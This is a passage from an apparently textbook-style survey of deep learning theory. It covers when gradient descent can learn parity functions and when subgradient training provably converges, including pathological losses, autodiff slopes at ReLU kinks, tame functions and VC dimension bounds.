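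The memory stores each bit in the sign of a weight. The computing part can switch off the path from that weight to the output by cancelling the signal to exactly 0. The activation function is $x^3$ near 0, so its derivative at 0 is also 0 and the gradient step leaves the weight unchanged. Abbe and Sandon choose the learning rate so that, if the path is on and the network gives a wrong answer, the gradient step multiplies the weight by −1, which flips the stored bit.

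The network still can't store an example it answers correctly, because the loss is then zero and no weight changes. The designer therefore has the network take a random label from an extra input, prepare to store the example with that label, and output the opposite label. This output is wrong only when the random label is right, so the gradient step writes examples into memory only with their correct labels. When the random label is wrong, nothing changes, so half the examples are lost.

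For parities of 100 bits, the memory needs 10,100 bits to store 100 examples and their labels, plus a few more for a counter. When a new input arrives, the circuit checks whether it is a combination of stored inputs. If so, the network outputs the matching combination of stored labels. If not, it tries to store the new example. After about 200 such attempts, the network has enough examples to answer correctly on every input.

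The same method works for any learning algorithm that runs in polynomial time on polynomially many examples. Abbe and Sandon prove that SGD can train some network of polynomial size to almost the same accuracy. The construction tolerates small errors in the weights and gradients. The designer doesn't know the target and the network learns it from examples, so the earlier rule against preset answers doesn't exclude this counterexample. Abbe and Sandon conclude that nobody can prove a negative result about deep learning without adding further constraints.

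### Noise and large batches

The emulation relies on seeing one example at a time, whereas full gradient descent averages over all of them. Random parities are among the families that Abbe and Sandon's theorem on noisy gradient descent rules out, and the theorem also covers batches. Suppose each step uses a batch of $b$ fresh examples and adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every weight. For any architecture and any starting weights,

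$$\text{accuracy} \le \frac12 + \frac{J}{\sigma}\left(\frac1b + \mathrm{CP}\right)^{1/4}$$

Here $J$, the "junk flow", adds up the sizes of all the gradient steps in a training run whose labels are coin tosses.

The proof compares training on the real labels with training on labels chosen by coin toss. At each step, low cross-predictability keeps the two gradients close together for most targets, and the noise hides the small difference. The final weights therefore have almost the same distribution in both runs, and weights trained on coin tosses can't predict the target.

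Suppose $J/\sigma$ is 1,000. For a random parity of 50 bits out of 100, the bound limits full gradient descent to an accuracy of 50.006%. For a parity of three bits, the term added to 1/2 is about 50, so the bound is far above 100% and excludes nothing. This fits the general result that, with polynomial limits on everything else, full gradient descent with noise can learn random parities of $k$ bits only if $k$ stays constant as $n$ grows. To learn parities of three bits, a designer can have the first layer compute all 161,700 possible products of three bits.

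The noise that prevents gradient descent from learning can be tiny. The same noise in the labels wouldn't stop Gaussian elimination, because the learner could round it away. But the bound is informative only for enormous batches. With $J/\sigma$ at 1,000, batches need about $10^{16}$ examples for the bound to keep accuracy below 60%. The theorem therefore doesn't show whether emulation is possible at the batch sizes people use.

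### How precisely training computes the gradient

Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, give a sharper answer by replacing the noise with rounding. They limit each entry of the gradient to between −1 and 1 and round it to a multiple of some small number $\rho$. The outcome depends on how $\rho$ compares with the batch size $b$:

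- If $b\rho < 1/8$, SGD on a suitably designed network can emulate any algorithm that learns from examples.
- If $b\rho^2$ is larger than a constant times the logarithm of the number of steps and weights, SGD can do no more than a statistical query algorithm, which sees only noisy averages over the data. Such algorithms can't learn random parities efficiently.

With $\rho = 1/256$, emulation works for batches of fewer than 32 examples and becomes impossible at some batch size above 65,536. The theorems don't cover the sizes in between.

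The first condition comes from counting. If a designer makes each example contribute either 0 or 1 to an entry of the gradient, the batch average is a whole number divided by $b$. With a small enough rounding error, the network can recover that number exactly. It can then extract a single example by choosing a label and then one bit at a time. With batches of 1,000, it might first count the examples whose label is 1 and find 503. It picks the label 1 with probability 503/1,000, takes a new batch, and counts how many of the examples with that label have a 1 as their first bit. If the bits are random, each choice roughly halves the number of matches. After about ten rounds, a batch usually contains only one match, and the network can read its remaining bits from the averages. If a batch contains no match, the network tries another.

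Emulation therefore doesn't require seeing examples one at a time. Full gradient descent on a fixed set of $m$ examples can emulate any algorithm that uses $m$ examples, if $\rho < 1/(8m)$. The number of binary digits required grows only with the logarithm of the batch size. A standard single-precision number has 24 significant binary digits, which is enough for batches of up to about two million. In much of ordinary training, rounding alone therefore wouldn't prevent emulation. Emulation doesn't happen there because nobody starts from a network built for it.

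### Training that treats all inputs alike

Abbe and Boix-Adserà (2022), in *On the non-universality of deep learning*, restrict the starting weights through symmetry. Suppose we shuffle the 100 input bits in the same way in every training example and every test example. An ordinary network with random starting weights should do equally well with or without the shuffle. In their definition, a training algorithm $A$, which turns a data distribution $D$ into a function, is equivariant under a group of transformations if for every $g$ in the group

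$$A(D) \overset{d}{=} A(g(D)) \circ g$$

The sign $\overset{d}{=}$ means that both sides have the same distribution, since the starting weights are random.

A fully connected network meets this condition for shuffles if its first-layer weights are drawn independently from one distribution. Shuffling the inputs has the same effect as shuffling those weights, and the shuffled weights were just as likely to be drawn. If the distribution is symmetric about zero, the network also meets the condition for changing the signs of some inputs. If the distribution is also normal, the network meets it for rotations as well. Some other architectures have smaller symmetry groups. Training is equivariant under shifts for a convolutional network whose filters wrap around the edges of the image, and under reordering of the input symbols for a transformer with no position information.

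The condition applies to training, not to the network itself. A fully connected network usually gives a different output when we shuffle its inputs, even though its training is equivariant. Other researchers build a symmetry into the architecture, so it holds for every setting of the weights. Kiani, Le and colleagues (2024) show in *On the hardness of learning under symmetries* that this doesn't make networks easy to learn by gradient descent. For several such architectures, including shallow graph networks and convolutional networks, they prove that learning the whole class of functions the architecture can compute takes more than polynomial effort.

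With this definition, we can prove that noisy gradient descent fails on a single target, because, as noted earlier, random starting weights give no advantage to one set of bits over another of the same size. Take the parity $f$ of the first 50 bits out of 100. For any shuffle $g$ of the bits, $f \circ g$ is the parity of some set of 50 bits, and training succeeds on it with the same probability as on $f$. A network that learns $f$ must therefore be able to learn all $10^{29}$ such parities. Noisy gradient descent can't do this, so it can't learn $f$.

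Abbe and Boix-Adserà measure the size of the family with a quantity they call alignment, the best average squared correlation that any single function can have with the transformed targets. For a parity of $k$ bits out of $n$, the alignment $C$ under shuffles and sign changes is again $1/\binom{n}{k}$. After $T$ steps with step size $\eta$, noise $\tau$ and gradients of length at most $R$,

$$\Pr[\text{loss} \le 1 - \varepsilon] \le \frac{\eta R\sqrt{TC}}{2\tau} + \frac{C}{\varepsilon}$$

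where 1 is the loss of a network that always outputs 0. Suppose that $\eta R/\tau$ is 1,000 and training lasts a million steps. For the parity of the first 50 bits, the chance of lowering the loss by even 1% is then less than two in a billion. The theorem is informative at this size, and it concerns one particular target.

Equivariance alone wouldn't rule out emulation, because Gaussian elimination also treats all the bits alike. The proof needs noisy full gradients to exclude Gaussian elimination. For SGD on single examples, Abbe and Boix-Adserà choose a different target, the sum of all the ±1 inputs modulo 8, with random noise in the labels. A network could be preset to compute this function. But a fully connected network with independent, symmetric starting weights must learn it equally well under any unknown pattern of sign changes in the inputs. They show that doing so would solve the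 problem of learning parities from noisy labels, which cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can do. The label noise rules out Gaussian elimination, because a few wrong equations spoil the whole solution.

### Why symmetry doesn't cover the full parity

The argument doesn't show that the parity of all 100 bits is hard to learn. Shuffling the bits leaves this function unchanged, and changing the signs of some inputs can only multiply it by −1. Its family therefore consists of $f$ and $-f$, so the alignment is 1 and the bound excludes nothing. Rotations can't be used to enlarge the family, because the theorem requires transformations that preserve the distribution of the inputs, and most rotations turn a list of ±1 values into a list containing other values.

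The same is true of parities that leave out only a few bits. There are as many ways to leave out three bits as to choose three, so there are only 161,700 parities of 97 out of 100 bits. Every function of $n$ bits is a weighted sum of parities, and Abbe and Boix-Adserà use this to describe which functions noisy gradient descent can learn at least slightly better than by always outputting 0. With fully connected networks and symmetric, independent starting weights, it can do so exactly when the sum has a non-negligible weight on a parity of very few bits or of nearly all bits. Two layers are enough, and adding more doesn't make any other functions learnable in this sense.

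Yet the network's task on the images of 169 squares was to compute the full parity, and it failed. Statistical query theory can't account for this failure, because a learner that only has to handle one known function can output that function. Abbe and Boix-Adserà left the explanation as an open problem.

### Starting from normally distributed weights

Shoshani and Shamir solved this problem for one setup. Their network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. All weights start as independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. Each step uses the full gradient with step size $\eta$ and adds fresh noise from the same distribution. The linear loss is the negative of the average product of output and target, so a perfect network has a loss of −1 and a network that always outputs 0 has a loss of 0.

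For any fixed parity of $k$ bits, they prove that after $T$ steps the loss is within $e^{-k/18}$ of zero, with probability at least

$$1 - \left(\frac{\eta\sqrt T}{2\sigma} + T + 2\right)e^{-k/18}$$

The theorem requires at least 30 input bits, and $k$ must be at least 72 times a logarithm that depends on the width, the number of inputs, $\sigma$ and $T$. These conditions hold for the full parity of 2,000 bits with 2,001 hidden neurons, $\sigma = 0.01$ and a million steps, and the loss almost certainly stays within $10^{-48}$ of zero. For 100 bits, $e^{-k/18}$ is about 0.004, so the guarantee holds for only about 250 steps. The theorem explains why the difficulty grows so fast with the number of bits, but its constants are too loose to account for failures at the sizes people test.

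An example with three bits shows how the signal can disappear. The gradient for a hidden neuron's weights depends on the target's values on the inputs that activate the neuron. Suppose the weights are (1, 1, 1), so the neuron is active when at least two inputs are +1. The four inputs that activate it have parities +1, −1, −1 and −1. Their sum is −2, and dividing by the eight possible inputs gives a signal of −0.25. With weights (3, 1, 1), the neuron is active whenever $x_1 = 1$. The four parities are now +1, −1, −1 and +1, so the signal is zero.

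With 101 bits and equal weights, the signal is still about 0.04. For normally distributed weights, Shoshani and Shamir prove that its mean square is less than $6e^{-k/4}$, so its typical size is less than 0.00001. The signal is strong at some points, such as those where all the weights are equal, but these points are extremely rare. Elsewhere the noise is much larger than the gradient, so the weights move at random and are very unlikely to reach one of these points.

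The linear loss matters because the proof needs the distribution of the weights to stay roughly the same in every direction. Squared loss disturbs that, and Shoshani and Shamir can handle it only for a single neuron. When $k$ is even, some setting of that neuron lowers the squared loss by at least $1/(8k^2)$, but training lowers it by only an exponentially small amount. Squared loss with a full hidden layer is still an open problem, as is ordinary SGD. Shoshani and Shamir conjecture that parities are hard for an extremely broad class of architectures, but the conjecture needs a restriction because contrived networks can learn parities. They say that identifying the right class is an open problem.

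### Starting from random signs

The example with equal weights suggests a way to learn the full parity. In *Learning High-Degree Parities*, Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024) start each hidden weight at +1 or −1 by a coin toss. All weights then have the same size, so every neuron's signal is as strong as with weights of (1, 1, 1, …). They prove that, with enough hidden neurons, one full gradient step on the output weights makes the network correct on every input. The network needs on the order of $n^4$ ReLU neurons, or $n^2$ if the neurons' outputs are capped at 5. The same method can learn parities that leave out a fixed number of bits, but it needs more neurons.

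These starting weights don't depend on the target, and training from them is equivariant under shuffles and sign changes. The claim that no network can learn the full parity from random starting weights is therefore false. Abbe and colleagues also prove that the claim becomes true for two-layer ReLU networks trained by noisy gradient descent with the linear loss if the starting weights come from a normal distribution. The two setups can be otherwise identical, and the proof covers every parity that includes at least half the bits.

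They also studied the cases in between, and the table shows their results for the full parity of $n$ bits. The experiments used 50 bits, ReLU networks with three hidden layers of 512, 512 and 64 neurons, and SGD with batches of 64.

| Starting weights | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| +1 or −1 | Learned | Proof and experiment |
| +1 or −1, plus normal noise of size at most about $1/n$ | Learned | Proof |
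| +1 or −1, plus normal noise of size 0.1 or 0.2 | Partly learned at 50 bits, not at larger sizes | Experiment |
| +1 or −1, plus normal noise above some constant size | Not learned | Proof, for the linear loss |
| Normal distribution | Not learned | Proof, for the linear loss |
| −2, −1, 1 or 2 | Not learned | Experiment |
| +1 or −1, with a fifth, a third or half of the weights set to 0 | Not learned | Experiment |

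The experiments trained deeper networks and used a different loss from the negative proofs, so the failure isn't limited to two layers or to the linear loss. They also show that the exception is narrow, since even other simple sets of whole numbers fail. Nobody has yet found the exact amount of noise at which learning stops.

A claim about learning this target has to name the distribution of the starting weights to be true. People often call a setup "standard" when those weights are independent and random, but that description covers both the case that works and the cases that fail. The negative theorem covers weights from a normal distribution, which are much more common than random signs.

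Abbe and colleagues also offer a test that doesn't need a family of targets. They compare the gradient for the actual target with the gradient for random labels, and call the average squared difference the gradient alignment. Suppose it is at most $\varepsilon$ at the starting weights and remains so when we add normal noise to them, up to the total amount that training adds. After $T$ steps with noise $\tau$, the accuracy is then at most

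$$\frac12 + \frac{T\sqrt\varepsilon}{2\tau}$$

The result holds for any network whose last layer is a weighted sum, with any distribution of inputs, but only for the linear loss. A researcher can estimate the alignment numerically for a proposed network and target. For a single ReLU neuron, Abbe and colleagues found that the alignment shrank slowly with the number of bits when the weights were random signs, and much faster when they were normally distributed.

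### Learning parity in steps

Gradient descent does better when part of the target is easy to learn, which isn't true of the targets so far. For example, $x_1x_2x_3$ is harder to learn than $x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$, where the three bits are hidden among $n$. In the second function, a network can first find $x_1$, then use it to find $x_2$, and then $x_3$. Abbe and Boix-Adserà prove that noisy gradient descent needs on the order of $n^3$ steps for the first function whenever training is equivariant under shuffles and the step size, noise and gradient limit stay fixed. For functions like the second, they cite an earlier result that SGD on wide two-layer networks needs only about $n$ examples.

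The training data can also supply the steps. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, train a one-layer transformer to write out intermediate results before it answers, as language models do when they reason step by step. They split the parity of $k$ bits into a tree of pairwise products. For $k = 4$, the transformer first writes $x_1x_2$ and $x_3x_4$, then multiplies them. At each step, attention only has to pick out the right two earlier values, $a$ and $b$, and average them. A fixed function then turns the average into the product. If $a$ and $b$ are equal, the average is 1 or −1 and the function outputs 1, and if they differ, the average is 0 and it outputs −1.

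If the loss covers every intermediate result, and training supplies the correct earlier values at each step, the transformer learns any such parity in a single gradient update. This is much easier because the transformer makes 63 separate choices, each among at most 13,041 pairs, instead of one choice among the about $2 \times 10^{27}$ ways to pick 64 bits out of 100. Kim and Suzuki also consider training in which the transformer has to build on its own earlier outputs. It still learns in a logarithmic number of updates if extra data help it check the intermediate steps.

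Kim and Suzuki prove that, without intermediate results, a parity over a fixed proportion of the bits is hard to learn for any differentiable model trained with slightly inaccurate gradients. Their proof assumes that an adversary can choose the errors, a stronger assumption than the random noise in Shoshani and Shamir's theorem. Kim and Suzuki's positive result also depends on a favourable design, because the attention scores depend only on position and they chose the fixed function to multiply two signs.

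The two results are compatible because the training data differ. The correct intermediate products depend on which bits belong to the parity, so examples that include these products reveal those bits to the learner. A claim that gradient descent cannot learn parities must therefore also include the condition that the learner sees only the inputs and the final answer.

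## Claims that training converges: excluding functions that are too irregular

Whether gradient descent learns a parity depends on the target, the starting weights and the data. A weaker claim, which can be stated without specifying any of these, is that if the steps shrink at a suitable rate, training converges to a stationary point, where the slope of the loss is zero in every direction.

A suitable rate usually means that the step sizes add up to infinity but their squares have a finite sum, as with steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The first condition lets the parameters move any distance during training, and the second keeps the total effect of random noise finite.

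The claim has three parts, which can fail separately:

1. The values of the loss converge.
2. Every limit point of the weights is stationary. (A limit point is one that the weights come arbitrarily close to again and again.)
3. The weights themselves converge.

### A smooth loss on which training goes in circles

The "Mexican hat" is a loss with two weights, which we can write as a distance $r$ from the centre and an angle $\theta$. Outside the circle $r = 1$ the loss is zero. Inside it,

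$$L = e^{-s}\big[1 - A\sin(\theta - s)\big], \qquad s = \frac{1}{1-r^2}, \qquad A = \frac{4r^4}{4r^4 + (1-r^2)^4}$$

The factor $e^{-s}$ makes a hill that slopes down to a flat brim, and the sine cuts a groove that winds around the hill.

Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. On the curve $\theta = s$ the sine is 0 and the cosine is 1, so the flow moves at the rates

$$\frac{dr}{dt} = e^{-s}\,\frac{2r}{(1-r^2)^2}\,(1-A), \qquad \frac{d\theta}{dt} = e^{-s}\,\frac{A}{r^2}$$

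Dividing the second by the first gives $d\theta/dr = 2r/(1-r^2)^2$, which is also the derivative of $s$. Weights that start on this curve therefore stay on it. As $r$ approaches 1, $s$ goes to infinity, so the weights circle the hill forever. They have made 8 turns by $r = 0.99$ and 80 by $r = 0.999$.

The loss and its gradient both go to zero, so only the third part of the claim fails. Nobody would notice the failure in practice, because at $r = 0.99$ the loss is already about $10^{-22}$. Requiring a smoother loss wouldn't prevent the failure, since all its derivatives exist at the brim and equal zero.

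### Losses with corners

ReLU networks have losses with corners, where the gradient doesn't exist. Theorists replace it with Clarke subgradients, which are the limits of gradients at nearby points and all weighted averages of those limits. For $|x|$ at 0, these are all the numbers from −1 to 1. A point is stationary if zero is one of its subgradients. Theorists usually assume that the loss is Lipschitz, meaning its steepness is limited, but some Lipschitz functions are worse counterexamples than the Mexican hat.

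*Examples of pathological dynamics of the subgradient method for Lipschitz path-differentiable functions* (Ríos-Zertuche, 2020) starts from a loss equal to the distance from the unit circle. At step $i$ the weights are at distance $1 + (-1)^i/i$ from the centre, so they zigzag across the circle while closing in on it. Each step also moves them around the circle by an angle of about $1/(i \log i)$. To make this sequence a run of gradient descent, Ríos-Zertuche tilts the loss slightly in a tiny disc around each of its points.

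The angles add up to infinity, so the weights keep circling and never converge. They move extremely slowly, and a lap that starts at step $m$ ends at about step $m^{535}$. Gradient flow on the same loss does converge, so a proof about gradient flow doesn't automatically apply to steps of finite size.

In a second example by Ríos-Zertuche, the loss values don't converge either. The weights follow a loop with two parts. One part is a fractal curve on which every point is stationary, even though the loss rises from 0 to 1 along it. The weights move slowly up this curve, then quickly down an ordinary curve back to the start. The points on the ordinary curve are also limit points, but they are not stationary.

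Daniilidis and Drusvyatskiy (2019), in *Pathological subgradient dynamics*, build a loss that rises during training. They use a set $A$ of numbers that fills part of every interval, however short, but never all of it. Let $g$ be the function with $g(0) = 0$ whose slope is 1 on $A$ and −1 elsewhere. Both slopes occur near every point, so every number from −1 to 1 is a subgradient of $g$ everywhere. Now take the loss

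$$f(x, y) = -x + 2g(y)$$

and choose $A$ so that it fills at least three quarters of every interval from 0 to $t$. At every point, $(-1, -2)$ is a subgradient, so training may move in the opposite direction, $(1, 2)$. After time $t$ it reaches $(t, 2t)$. There $g$ is at least $t$, so the loss is at least $-t + 2t = t$.

With four weights, a path can also repeat forever without touching a stationary point. A version with finite steps stays bounded and keeps away from all stationary points for any step sizes that meet the usual conditions.

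| Example | Do the loss values converge? | Are all limit points stationary? | Do the weights converge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican hat, gradient flow | Yes | Yes | No |
| Zigzag around a circle | Yes | Yes | No |
| Loop with a fractal part | No | No | No |
| Four weights, finite steps | No | No | No |

The last example needs an adversary who picks an unhelpful subgradient at each step. Ríos-Zertuche's examples need no adversary because the loss is smooth at every point that training visits.

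Restricting the claim to typical Lipschitz functions wouldn't help. Daniilidis and Drusvyatskiy cite a result showing that Lipschitz functions that are typical, in a precise topological sense, have the same defect as $g$.

### The slope that software returns

Training software doesn't always compute a subgradient. Automatic differentiation breaks a program into simple operations and combines their derivatives by the chain rule. TensorFlow and PyTorch, two widely used libraries, set the derivative of ReLU at 0 to 0. Kakade and Lee (2018), in *Provably Correct Automatic Subdifferentiation for Qualified Programs*, show what this does to the function

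$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

The function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ equals $x$, so its slope is 1 everywhere. But at $x = 0$ the software computes the slope as $\mathrm{ReLU}'(0) + \mathrm{ReLU}'(0)$, and because it sets $\mathrm{ReLU}'(0) = 0$, it returns 0.

Setting $\mathrm{ReLU}'(0) = 1/2$ would fix this case but not $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x)) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, which also equals $x$. If $\mathrm{ReLU}'(0) = a$, the software returns $a^2 + a$ for the derivative at 0, which should be 1. The only positive $a$ that gives 1 is $(\sqrt5 - 1)/2 \approx 0.618$, so no single value works for both programs.

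The derivative that automatic differentiation returns depends on how the program is written as well as on the function it computes. *On the numerical reliability of nonsmooth autodiff* (2024) describes two PyTorch programs that compute the largest of four numbers. The difference between their outputs is always zero, but PyTorch can return a nonzero derivative for it.

An error in the computed slope can stop training. Suppose the loss is $(x - 1)^2$, and the program computes $x$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. If training starts at $x = -0.25$ with a learning rate of 0.1, the first step moves $x$ to exactly 0. There the software returns a slope of 0 when the true slope is −2, so training stops at a loss of 1.

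In this example, a random start almost never leads to a corner, but in other networks ReLU can receive exactly 0 with substantial probability. In a network with two neurons per layer, no biases and weights drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, both neurons in the first layer output 0 a quarter of the time if only one input is nonzero. Every neuron in the next layer then receives exactly 0. *Conservative set valued fields, automatic differentiation, stochastic gradient methods and deep learning* (Bolte and Pauwels, 2019) measured how often this happens in random networks and found that the probability is far from negligible for some sizes. A convergence proof therefore can't assume that every operation has a derivative at the points where training evaluates it.

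### Conservative fields

Bolte and Pauwels repair the theory by accepting what the software returns and asking which properties it still has. A conservative field $D$ assigns to each point a set of permitted slopes, such that the total change around any closed path $\gamma$ is zero:

$$\int_0^1 \max\big\{\,v \cdot \gamma'(t) \,:\, v \in D(\gamma(t))\,\big\}\; dt = 0$$

The expression inside the integral is the rate at which the loss would change along the path if $v$ were its gradient. The maximum means that the total must be zero even for the least favourable choice of slopes. (Each set must also be nonempty, closed and bounded, and limits of permitted slopes must themselves be permitted.)

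For the function $x$, we can permit the slope 1 everywhere and also the slope 0 at the point 0. A path that crosses 0 spends no time there, and a path that stays there has zero velocity, so the wrong slope never contributes to the integral. But permitting the slope 0 on a whole interval would violate the condition.

A conservative field agrees with the true gradient except on a set of zero volume. If each simple operation in a program comes with a conservative field, the chain rule combines them into a conservative field for the whole program. This can fail for Clarke subgradients, as the example with ReLU shows.

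The disadvantage is that more points count as stationary, including 0 in the example with loss $(x-1)^2$. Bolte and Pauwels (2020) prove in *A mathematical model for automatic differentiation in machine learning* that mini-batch SGD with a random start avoids such artificial points with probability one. In the example, only isolated starting values such as −0.25 lead to 0. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, so it doesn't cover rounding.

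### What makes a function tame

Conservative fields take care of the software, but the loss can still be too irregular. A fractal curve or an endlessly winding groove needs infinitely many features, and the usual way to exclude such things comes from mathematical logic. An o-minimal structure is a collection of sets on the line, in the plane, in three-dimensional space and so on, with the following properties:

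1. It contains the unions, intersections and complements of its sets.
2. If it contains a set, it also contains the set extended along a new axis.
3. It contains the shadow that any of its sets casts when we drop one coordinate.
4. It contains the solutions of every polynomial equation.
5. On the line, it contains only finite collections of points and intervals.

A function is tame, or definable, if its graph belongs to such a collection. The first four properties let us build new sets, and the fifth limits what we can start with. For example, the set of numbers $x \ge 0$ is the shadow of the parabola $x = y^2$. This lets us use inequalities to define sets, so ReLU is tame because its graph is two half-lines joined at a point. Composing two tame functions also gives a tame function, because the graph of $g(f(x))$ is the shadow of the set of points $(x, y, z)$ with $y = f(x)$ and $z = g(y)$.

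| Function | Tame? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomials, ReLU | Yes | Finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities describe the graph |
| Exponential | Yes | Alex Wilkie proved in 1996 that some o-minimal structure contains it |
| Logarithm | Yes | It is the inverse of the exponential |
| Softmax | Yes | It combines exponentials, sums and division |
| Sine on a bounded interval | Yes | It oscillates only finitely often |
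| Sine on the whole line | No | Its zeros are infinitely many separate points |
| Floor on the whole line | No | It equals its input at exactly the whole numbers |

All the functions in a network must belong to the same structure. In practice, this is easy to check from a list of the network's operations. *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) includes attention among the operations that qualify.

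None of the earlier counterexamples is tame. The loss rises and falls infinitely often on a straight line from the centre of the Mexican hat to its brim. The zigzag example has infinitely many separate tilted discs, and the set $A$ is not a finite collection of points and intervals.

*Stochastic subgradient method converges on tame functions* (Davis, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues, 2018) uses "tame" in a wider sense. It requires only that the part of a set inside each ball belong to an o-minimal structure, so even sine on the whole line counts as tame.

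### What tameness guarantees about training

Davis and colleagues prove the first two parts of the naive claim for SGD under these assumptions:

- The loss is tame, and its steepness is limited on every bounded region.
- The step sizes add up to infinity, but their squares have a finite sum.
- The weights stay bounded.
- Each step follows a subgradient plus random noise. The noise averages zero given everything that has happened so far, and its variance has a limit that depends only on the current weights.

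With probability one, the loss values then converge and every limit point of the weights is stationary.

The proof uses the fact that a tame function divides the space of weights into finitely many smooth pieces that fit together neatly. For $|x|$, the pieces are the negative numbers, the point 0 and the positive numbers. At almost every moment, a path moves along the piece it is on, and all subgradients there give the same rate of change of the loss along the path. The ordinary chain rule therefore holds, and gradient flow lowers the loss at a rate equal to the squared length of the subgradient it follows. The loss therefore cannot rise as it does in Daniilidis and Drusvyatskiy's example.

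A tame loss also takes only finitely many values at its stationary points. This excludes the fractal loop, where the loss takes every value from 0 to 1 at stationary points. As its steps shrink, SGD follows the flow more and more closely, so the conclusions also hold for SGD.

Bolte and Pauwels extend the result to training that uses the slopes software returns, with mini-batches and step sizes that shrink faster than $1/\log k$ at step $k$. The stationary points in their result include the artificial ones these slopes create. *Stochastic Penalty-Barrier Method for Constrained Machine Learning* (2026) adapts the same proof approach to training under constraints.

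The third part of the claim, that the weights converge, is known for gradient flow that stays bounded on a tame loss. The flow's path has finite length, so the weights must approach a single point. The proof rescales the loss with a function $\varphi$ so that the rescaled loss has a slope of at least 1 wherever the loss is slightly above its limiting value. For $x^2$, we can use $\varphi(s) = \sqrt s$, which gives $|x|$, with a slope of 1 on both sides of 0. Once the loss is close enough to its limit, the path from then on can be no longer than the remaining drop in the rescaled loss. No such rescaling exists for the Mexican hat, where the loss drops by a finite amount along an infinitely long path.

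Bolte and Pauwels conjecture, but do not prove, that the weights converge under SGD when the loss is tame. The zigzag example shows why the proof for gradient flow isn't enough to establish this. Its loss has a slope of at least 1/2 away from the stationary points, so it needs hardly any rescaling, yet the steps still circle forever.

### When the weights grow without limit

The assumption of bounded weights fails in a common case. Suppose a network classifies all its training examples correctly, and the loss is the logistic loss $\ln(1 + e^{-z})$, where $z$ is positive for a correct answer and larger for a more confident one. If doubling the weights makes every answer more confident, the loss has no minimum, and gradient flow sends the weights to infinity. Adding a constraint or a suitable penalty can keep them bounded, but this changes the loss.

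Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, ask instead whether the direction of the weights converges. The direction determines the predicted classes if the network is homogeneous, meaning that multiplying all its weights by $c$ multiplies its output by $c^L$ for some fixed $L$. The six-weight network has $L = 2$, because doubling the weights in both layers multiplies the output by 4.

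Under gradient flow, the direction of the weights provably converges if the network is homogeneous and tame, its steepness is limited on every bounded region, the task has two classes, and the loss is logistic or exponential. The theorem starts late in training, when the total loss is already below the loss of a single undecided answer ($\ln 2$ for the logistic loss), so the network already classifies every training example correctly. It doesn't require a particular number of neurons or distribution of starting weights.

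The convergence claim is false without the tameness assumption. A homogeneous version of the Mexican hat function meets every other assumption and can have as many continuous derivatives as we like, but during training the direction of its parameters spirals forever instead of converging.

Homogeneity is the more restrictive condition, because it excludes biases and connections that skip layers. Ji and Telgarsky experimented with a standard image network that has both, and the normalized confidence of its answers still stabilized. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) uses tameness again to prove directional convergence for some networks that aren't homogeneous.

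### Why a tame network of fixed size can't approximate everything

Tameness also affects the claims about size. If a tame network has a single weight and classifies an input as positive when the output is above zero, then for each input, the weights that give a positive answer form a finite number of intervals. A basic theorem about o-minimal structures gives a single limit $K$ on this number that holds for all inputs.

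With $m$ inputs, these intervals have at most $2Km$ endpoints, which divide the line of weights into at most $4Km + 1$ parts, counting each endpoint as a part. The labels can't change within a part, so the network can produce at most $4Km + 1$ labellings. If $m$ is large enough, this is fewer than the $2^m$ possible labellings. For $K = 3$ and $m = 7$, the network can produce at most 85 of the 128 labellings, so its VC dimension is at most 6.

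This argument does not apply to the classifier $\sin(ax)$ because no single $K$ works for all inputs. As $a$ goes from 0 to $\pi$, the output is positive on 4 intervals for the input 8, on 8 intervals for the input 16, and so on.

With $p$ weights, the number of labellings grows at most like $m^p$, and $2^m$ also eventually exceeds $m^p$, so every tame network of fixed size has a finite VC dimension. *Every Feedforward Neural Network Definable in an o-Minimal Structure* (2026) states that such networks therefore have finite sample complexity, which means that a finite number of examples is enough to reach any given accuracy relative to the best choice of weights.

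If a fixed architecture could approximate every continuous function, its VC dimension would be infinite. For any finite set of points with positive and negative labels, some continuous function equals 1 at the positive points and −1 at the negative ones. A network within 1/2 of that function would have the right sign at each point, so the architecture could produce every labelling of every finite set. No tame architecture has infinite VC dimension, so every fixed-size universal approximator must use a function that isn't tame. This generalizes Yarotsky's result, since Pfaffian functions are tame.

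The limit can still be very large, and tameness doesn't restrict the precision of the weights. For example, the deep ReLU network that reads a table from the digits of a weight is tame.

*Deep Learning as the Disciplined Construction of Tame Objects* (2025) extends this view to deep learning as a whole. *Fast approximation and learning of binary classification tasks in o-minimal structures* (2026) assumes that the targets are tame as well. If the targets form a single tame family, ReLU networks can approximate all of them, with bounds whose constants depend on the family but not on the individual target.

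### No promise of speed or low loss

A stationary point can be a poor place to stop. Davis and colleagues mention the tame loss

$$f(x) = (1 - \max(0, x))^2$$

as a simple case that earlier convergence theorems didn't cover. Its minimum is 0, at $x = 1$. But for every negative $x$ the loss is 1 and the slope is 0, so training that starts there never moves. This agrees with the theorem, because every one of those points is stationary. The point $x = 0$ counts as stationary too, although moving to the right lowers the loss. The slopes on its two sides are 0 and −2, so 0 is among its subgradients.

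The theorem also doesn't estimate how long convergence takes. After $k$ steps, the expected gap to the minimum is of order $k^{-1/2}$ for convex losses, and the expected size of the gradient is of order $k^{-1/4}$ for smooth losses. Davis and colleagues prove no comparable rate for tame losses in general, so no finite training run could contradict their theorem. The ReLU networks in Shoshani and Shamir's theorem on parities also have tame losses, but a million steps of noisy gradient descent can leave those losses almost unchanged.

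## Claims about very wide networks

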